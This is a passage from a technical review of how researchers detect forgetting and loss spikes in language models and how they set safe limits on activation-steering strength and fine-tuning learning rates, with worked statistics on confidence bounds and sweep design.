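Measuring KL on old text would be more complete, but it is less clearly a warning, because it may detect forgetting that has already happened. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) defines forgetting as a change in a model's outputs on earlier data, and by that definition KL measures forgetting itself. The paper also found that text generated by the model could replace its pretraining data to prevent forgetting, so an experimenter without the original data could perhaps use such text for monitoring too.

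Some measurements can be used to rank the risk of forgetting before training starts. Han and colleagues used token counts in new training texts to rank how much forgetting each would cause in a given model. Sharpness can be used similarly, since sharper versions of a model tended to forget more. Neither measurement shows whether a particular run has begun to go wrong.

### Signals before the loss rises

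Researchers have had more success with a different failure, in which the training loss spikes or diverges. Sharpness is an imperfect warning sign of this failure. In the simplest case, training diverges when sharpness exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate. But Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, trained a small transformer and found several curvatures 5% to 14% above that limit without divergence. The curvature along the direction of the actual step was equal to the limit.

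*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) also found that the direction in which curvature is measured matters. In a transformer with about ten million parameters, a refined measure of curvature along the gradient matched all seven loss spikes. But curvature crossed the limit as a spike began, so monitoring it may leave little time to prevent the spike.

The length of the gradient gives little more warning. In the first phase of training in *K2-Horizon*, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high for each rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the gradient's length over the last ten steps. Rises 11 to 100 steps before a spike had no measurable association with it. Spikes began at most about once in 800 steps, so even a rise of two standard deviations would bring the chance of a spike at the next step to only about one in 200. *K2-Horizon* also notes that a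 rise so close to a spike may already be part of it. Most spikes were harmless, and half of the spikes in the first phase of the final run lasted four steps or fewer.

*Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023), an older study of models that read images and text, found a slightly earlier signal. It measured the ratio of the size of current gradients in one early layer to Adam's running estimate of that size. Of 30 loss spikes, 28 came one to eight steps after a jump in this ratio. A program could shrink the next updates in that time, but a person couldn't. The same ratio in other layers didn't predict spikes. The figure of 28 out of 30 also doesn't show how many jumps were false alarms.

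Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, report a much longer lead. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with eight billion parameters and deliberately introduced rounding errors into the calculation of its attention gradients. The loss turned upwards near step 19,000. At step 15,000 the loss and the length of the gradient were still falling, and the score on HellaSwag was still improving, but the recent weight changes already looked different from those in a healthy run:

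| Measurement at step 15,000 | Percentage of the healthy run's value |
|---|---|
| Size of weight changes over the last 500 steps | 104% |
| Stable rank of those changes | 51% |
| Stable rank of the weights themselves | 96% |

Stable rank is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of them. It is 10 if the matrix has ten equally strong components, and close to 1 if a single component dominates. The rounding errors kept pushing the weights in the same few directions, so the changes became concentrated while their total size stayed almost normal. Monitoring only their size would have missed the fault, much as the measures of movement failed for Joshi and colleagues.

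This is the clearest example here of a signal that moves before the loss and leaves time to stop, but the researchers had introduced a known fault themselves. Reading the signal also requires a healthy run for comparison, which most experimenters don't have. *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training* (2025) found that no fixed threshold works for stable rank and several other common measures, because their normal values depend too heavily on the model and the type of failure. It proposes tracking how each layer's inputs line up with the strongest direction of its weight matrix. Before the loss explodes, nearly all the inputs move to the same side of that direction, which an experimenter can recognise without a healthy run.

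Huang and colleagues also observed false alarms. In mixture-of-experts models, they measured the entropy of the router's choices, which falls when the router puts nearly all its weight on one expert. The entropy fell early in several runs at higher learning rates, then recovered in some of them. Stopping at the first fall would have ended the runs that later recovered, so the researchers recommend watching for a sustained fall instead.

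None of these signals predicts forgetting during fine-tuning. A model can lose older abilities while its loss on the new task falls smoothly, without spiking.

### Critical slowing down

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for warning signals that don't depend on the details of a system. The best known is critical slowing down, which Marten Scheffer and colleagues popularised in 2009. *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations* (Kato and Masuda, 2026) explains that as a system approaches some thresholds, it recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. The effects of successive disturbances then overlap, so measurements vary more and each one becomes more like the last. Researchers therefore look for rising variance and autocorrelation (the correlation between a series and its own earlier values).

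Gradient descent on a parabola with curvature λ shows the effect exactly. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ, so the number of steps needed to halve it is

ln 2 / (−ln |1 − ηλ|)

The table shows what happens as ηλ approaches the limit of 2. The variance is for a run where each step also adds random noise with variance 1.

| ηλ | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.95 | 1.99 | 1.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to halve the error | 1 | 7 | 14 | 69 | 693 |
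| Variance of the error | 1.3 | 5.3 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| Correlation with the previous step | −0.50 | −0.90 | −0.95 | −0.99 | −0.999 |

Recovery slows sharply and the variance grows, as the theory predicts. But the correlation between neighbouring steps approaches −1 instead of 1, because each step overshoots and the error changes sign. A program that flags only rising autocorrelation would therefore give no warning. Comparing every second step solves this, with correlations of 0.90 at ηλ = 1.95 and 0.98 at ηλ = 1.99. Slow recovery alone is also ambiguous, because very small steps cause it too. The error takes 14 steps to halve at ηλ = 0.05, the same as at ηλ = 1.95.

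In real networks, sharpness can stay around 2/η for much of training without any collapse, so a warning that triggers near that limit could stay on throughout a successful run.

Critical slowing down may not apply to steering. Steering doesn't change the weights, and each strength is a separate run that retains nothing from the one before, so there is no gradual approach to a threshold and no recovery to measure between strengths. The model could still recover within one long answer, because each token affects the next. An experimenter could insert a repeated phrase at each strength and count how many tokens the model takes to return to normal text. The theory also doesn't cover a single oversized edit, which takes the model past the threshold in one step, or a long series of small edits, because nothing pulls the weights back after each one.

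There seems to be no published test of critical slowing down as a warning of capability loss in a language model, and its record elsewhere is a reason for caution. In *Echoes Before Collapse*, Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025) simulated six systems, both as they moved towards a threshold and as they stayed put while random noise temporarily increased. Variance rose in both cases, and in most of the systems it distinguished between them no better than guessing. A harder batch of training data could likewise raise variance when no threshold is near. The neural network they trained to tell the two cases apart did much better in simulations, but it missed the warning pattern in two of five real records.

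One-off shocks also cause false alarms. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) gives the example of a severe drought, which can raise variance without bringing an ecosystem closer to collapse. It recommends checking that variance and autocorrelation show similar trends. That check would fail for gradient descent near its limit unless the experimenter compared every second step.

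The opposite error, missing a real warning, is likely in systems with many dimensions. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that stable behaviour in other directions can hide the growing variance in the direction that is about to fail. A language model has billions of directions, so the absence of a signal in its overall loss is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

Choosing what to measure can help. In simulated networks of 100 oscillators, Kato and Masuda found that about four well-chosen oscillators gave nearly as good a warning as all of them. But they chose those four by observing the whole network at 90% of the threshold, which they had located by pushing the network past it. The equivalent for a language model would be to break a copy and see which measurements changed before it broke.

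## Running a sweep and setting a limit

Neither advance calculations nor warning signals give a dependable limit on intervention strength, so experimenters still find it mainly by trial. They test a model at several strengths, measure the target effect and the capability loss at each, and keep the most effective setting with an acceptable loss. However, a setting that passes during the sweep often fails on new questions.

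### From a coarse sweep to a frozen choice

The experimenter chooses the unit of strength, the measurements and the largest acceptable loss before seeing any results. They then run a coarse sweep, testing a few strengths across a wide range. Doubling the strength each time is a sensible default when the experimenter doesn't know the right order of magnitude.

In an invented example, an experimenter measures relative strength and sets the limit at a loss of 3 points of accuracy. Accuracy falls by 0, 0, 1, 14 and 60 points at strengths of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The loss crosses the limit between 0.2 and 0.4, so the experimenter tests 0.25, 0.3 and 0.35, and finds losses of 1, 2 and 6 points. The crossing is therefore between 0.3 and 0.35. The experimenter chooses 0.25 to leave a margin, because the loss at 0.3 could easily exceed the limit on another set of questions, and then tests that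 strength on questions that weren't used to choose it.

A coarse sweep can miss a narrow usable range. Fan and colleagues tried 45 strengths for one of their two steering methods. They found that some concepts went from too little steering to incoherent answers within a small range of coefficients, while others changed gradually. If one strength has no effect and the next makes the text incoherent, the experimenter should test strengths between them before concluding that steering doesn't work.

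The final test needs separate questions because the best score in a sweep is partly luck. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of steering against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), tuned each coefficient on half of the questions and locked it before testing on the other half. The separation was incomplete because the study repeated the split several times, and 12% to 15% of the test questions had also been used in tuning. The study also chose coefficients only by the size of their effect, so it could pick one that damaged the model.

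Other selection rules have similar gaps. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) takes the largest coefficient up to which the target effect keeps rising, but this can continue after the model has lost other abilities. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) starts at a coefficient of 15 for each validation prompt and lowers it by one until the output stops repeating itself, then uses the average of the resulting coefficients for the test. If the coefficients for three prompts are 6, 9 and 15, the average is 10, which is too strong for two of them. A coefficient low enough to prevent repetition on nearly all the prompts would be safer.

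Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the largest strength before the output clearly degenerates. The experimenter then looks below it for the strength that gives the largest target effect while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit.

### A budget for lost ability

Raj worked out such a budget in detail and tested it. He first chose a layer for each behaviour based only on its target effect, then tried coefficients of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 in each direction. At each coefficient he measured the change in accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU, HellaSwag and the science questions in ARC-Challenge.

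To allow for chance, he resampled the questions 10,000 times, always keeping the steered and unsteered answers to a question together. This gives a range of plausible changes in accuracy, and the lower end of the range is the lower confidence bound. Raj's rule is to choose the coefficient α with the largest target effect, subject to

min Lₖ(α) ≥ −ε

where Lₖ is the lower bound for benchmark k, and ε is a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Because the rule uses the lowest of the three bounds, a gain on one benchmark can't compensate for a loss on another.

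The following figures are invented.

| Coefficient α | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in target effect (points) | 6 | 11 | 15 | 17 |
| Lowest of the three bounds (points) | −0.4 | −1.8 | −4.1 | −11 |

The rule selects a coefficient of 0.5 with a budget of 1 point, 1 with a budget of 3 and 1.5 with a budget of 5. Choosing by target effect alone would give 2, which gains two more points of effect but risks a much larger loss. If even the smallest coefficient exceeds the budget, the rule leaves the model unsteered.

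Raj applied the rule to seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in four models with seven or eight billion parameters. He steered each behaviour up and down, which gives 56 cases per budget. He then fixed the choices and tested them on new data. A choice passed if its target effect was still clearly above zero and all three benchmarks were again within the budget.

| Budget | Cases with a nonzero coefficient | Survived on new data |
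|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The target effect carried over to new data more reliably than the limit on loss. Its average gain was 0.125 during selection and 0.124 on new data. With a budget of 1 point, 23 of the 24 choices kept their effect, but only 9 stayed within the budget. With a budget of 3 points, 12 of 14 choices survived in the Qwen model but only 8 of 14 in the Mistral model. The higher survival rates at larger budgets don't mean that the models were damaged less, since the test on new data also allowed a larger loss.

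Other abilities declined even when the intervention stayed within the budget. With the settings chosen under the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell by an average of 10.24 points, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63%. The mathematics test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. But the large average drop is consistent with other experiments, in which written answers suffered more than multiple-choice ones. A budget based only on multiple-choice scores is therefore likely to miss much of the damage.

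### How much of the failure is noise

Raj acknowledges that the low survival rate at 1 point may be partly due to the width of the confidence bounds. By a rough calculation, this effect could be large.

Suppose steering switches 5% of 1,500 answers between right and wrong, equally often in each direction, so the true loss in accuracy is zero. Each question contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the change in accuracy. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives the standard deviation of this change per question as the square root of the share of answers that switch, here √0.05 or 0.224. Dividing by √1,500 gives a standard error of 0.58 percentage points.

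Even if measured accuracy doesn't change, the 95% lower bound is −0.95 points for a one-sided bound and −1.13 for a two-sided one. A harmless intervention would pass a 1-point budget on a single benchmark 53% of the time with the one-sided bound and 41% with the two-sided bound. It would pass on all three of three independent benchmarks of this size 15% and 7% of the time, respectively.

Raj's survival rate of 37.5% is higher than that, but harmless interventions would survive about as often if they switched 2% to 3% of answers. The result at 1 point is therefore weak evidence of real damage. Noise is a much poorer explanation at 3 points, where 11 of the 55 choices exceeded the budget, because a harmless intervention that switched 5% of answers would almost always pass. Unless steering switched far more than 5% of answers, most of those models probably did lose some ability.

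The remedy is more questions. For an 80% chance that a harmless intervention passes on one benchmark, Singh's formula gives

number of questions = 6.18 × c / m²

where c is the share of answers that switch and m is the budget, both as fractions. With c = 0.05, a 1-point budget needs about 3,100 questions and a 3-point budget about 340. Three independent benchmarks of that size would still all pass only 51% of the time. Singh found typical values of c of 4.5% on HellaSwag and 14% on MMLU, but in models that developers had compressed to save memory, so steering may give different values. At 14%, a 1-point budget needs about 8,700 questions.

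These numbers apply when the original and the changed model answer the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends this paired comparison because differences in difficulty between questions then largely cancel. For a model with 70% accuracy, using a separate set of 1,500 questions for each version would raise the standard error from 0.58 to 1.67 points.

Testing many strengths also raises the chance of accepting a harmful one. If ten strengths all break the limit and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), which is about choosing a threshold for accepting a model's answers, describes a simple solution in which the experimenter fixes the order of the tests in advance and stops at the first failure. To accept any harmful setting, the experimenter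 would have to wrongly pass the first harmful one in the sequence, which has a 5% chance of happening. For steering, the natural order is from weak to strong. However, one unlucky failure ends the scan too early.

### Searching over learning rates

A sweep takes more compute in fine-tuning, because every setting needs its own training run. Joshi and colleagues used their sweep of 21 settings per task (seven learning rates and three batch sizes) to check whether a shorter search would have found the best settings.

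The search begins with the smallest batch size and the middle learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁵. If scores on older abilities drop by more than 2 points on average, the next run uses a lower rate, and otherwise a higher one. Each run halves the remaining range, so this stage takes three runs. The experimenter picks the run with the best combined score (new-task gain minus average drop) and tries its learning rate with the next larger batch size. If the combined score improves, the search continues at that batch size. It didn't improve in any of the three tasks, so each search took four runs instead of 21.

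On chemistry and tool use, the four runs included the best of the 21. On the bar exam, the best run in the search had a combined score 2.72 points below the best of the 21. That better run used a rate of 50 and lost 9.9 points on older abilities, so the search, following the 2-point rule, moved towards lower rates and never tried 50. Whether this was a mistake depends on how much the developer values the older abilities. The combined score counts a point lost on them as equal to a point gained on the new task.

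The 2-point rule only guides the search and doesn't limit how many points the final choice can lose. The winning tool-use run lost 2.8 points. A developer who needs a firm limit would have to reject such runs, which on the bar exam would mean giving up more than two-thirds of the gain.

A small average loss can also include a large loss in one ability. The winning chemistry run lost only 1.4 points on average, but its score for following instructions fell by 9 points while its coding score rose by almost 6. It would exceed even a 5-point limit if the limit applied to each ability separately, as in Raj's method.

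Testing fewer abilities also saves computation. Joshi and colleagues found 23 sets of three benchmarks that could replace all nine on chemistry. On the other two tasks, 12 of these sets led to the same choices as all nine, while the other 11 sometimes led to a worse choice, but never by more than 1.4 points of combined score. A small set therefore seems good enough for choosing between runs, provided the experimenter has first tested the full set on one task.

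### Two tests for open-ended text

Some experiments have no obvious benchmark for the target effect. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) steered models towards pleasant or unpleasant states to see whether this changed their later choices. They used two tests to find a dose for each model that was strong enough to have an effect but left the text readable.

The first test was for coherence. A program rejected a reply if it had fewer than four words, if more than half of its three-word sequences were repeats, or if it had fewer than five different words per 20. At least 75% of the replies had to pass. The second test was for a change in content. The researchers ran the steered text through the unsteered model and measured how far the activations lay along the pleasant–unpleasant direction. They turned steering off because the added vector would itself register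 as a shift. The difference from ordinary text had to have the intended sign and a t-statistic (the difference divided by its standard error) of at least 2 in absolute value.

Berg and Kaiser chose the strongest dose that passed both tests in both directions. If a direction never passed the second test, they used its strongest coherent dose. As fractions of the residual stream's typical length, the chosen doses were 0.15 in a Gemma model, 0.30 in the OLMo and Qwen models, 0.60 in a Llama model, and 0.70 in a Mistral model.

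The rule takes little work to apply, but both tests are lenient. Up to a quarter of the replies can be broken, and fluent text that ignores the prompt passes. The second test gets easier to pass with more data. With 20 texts in each group, a t-statistic of 2 requires a difference of about 0.63 standard deviations, but with 200 it requires only 0.2. Requiring a minimum shift would avoid this. Passing the tests is also weak evidence that other abilities are intact. When Berg and Kaiser asked the models to repeat earlier passages word for word, the Gemma and Mistral models became less accurate as the dose rose, even within the range that the rule allowed.

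### When a sweep misleads

A fixed steering strength can become less effective when the prompts change. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose one strength per steering method on calibration data and kept it for all later tests. On questions about hallucination, steering raised a Llama 2 model's control score from 0.59 to 0.78. The steered score fell to 0.67 when the prompt also gave the model a role to play, and to 0.72 with a different prompt template. A Qwen model showed no drop, but steering had raised its score by only 0.06. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions on one subject, either politics or language research, and tested them on the other. In the nine cases where steering clearly worked on the original subject, the median vector kept 46.5% of its effect on the other subject.

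The effect of steering also depends on the form of the answer. In Raj's multiple-choice tests, steering could raise or lower every behaviour, but in free text only sycophancy clearly moved both ways. The judge's hallucination score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever way he steered. Steering Llama 3.1 away from refusal also left 7 of 24 long answers unfinished after 4,096 tokens, and steering it towards hallucination left 5 of 24 unfinished. These settings had all come from the 3-point budget.

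A sweep based on short answers is therefore a poor guide to long ones, especially since steering can make answers longer. Herbster and colleagues found that steering Llama 3.3 70B uniformly towards compassion lengthened its answers from about 360 to about 1,000 tokens at coefficients of 4 and above. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), models wrote long narratives by continuing from their own earlier passages, and incoherence rose most when the steering was constant. *VERS* (2026) steered reasoning models only at paragraph breaks, which make up 3% to 5% of tokens, and found no such build-up. Repetition even fell over the course of an answer. It is safest to run the sweep with the steering schedule and answer length that will be used in practice.

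The same applies to the software that picks each token. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) uses a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse words. The penalty improves steered text, but a limit measured with it may be too high for a model run without it.

Two interventions that are safe separately may not be safe together, so each combination needs its own sweep. If two steering vectors at right angles each have a relative strength of 0.2, their sum at the same layer has a relative strength of 0.28. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) combined vectors for language, conciseness and compliance with harmful requests, two at a time. The combinations could work when each vector was added at its own best layer, perhaps because the vectors were nearly at right angles.

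Binary search is risky when the damage doesn't grow steadily with strength. Suppose that, of strengths 1 to 7, 3, 6 and 7 would fail and the others would pass. A binary search tests 4, which passes, then 6, which fails, then 5, which passes. It selects 5 without testing 3. A scan from weak to strong would stop at 3 and select 2. The scan is too cautious if the failure at 3 was a fluke, but if that failure was real, the passes at 4 and 5 may be flukes. Settling this requires more questions at all three strengths. Ding and colleagues also saw target effects that rose and fell irregularly with strength. When several strengths had similar scores, they chose one whose neighbours also did well over an isolated peak.
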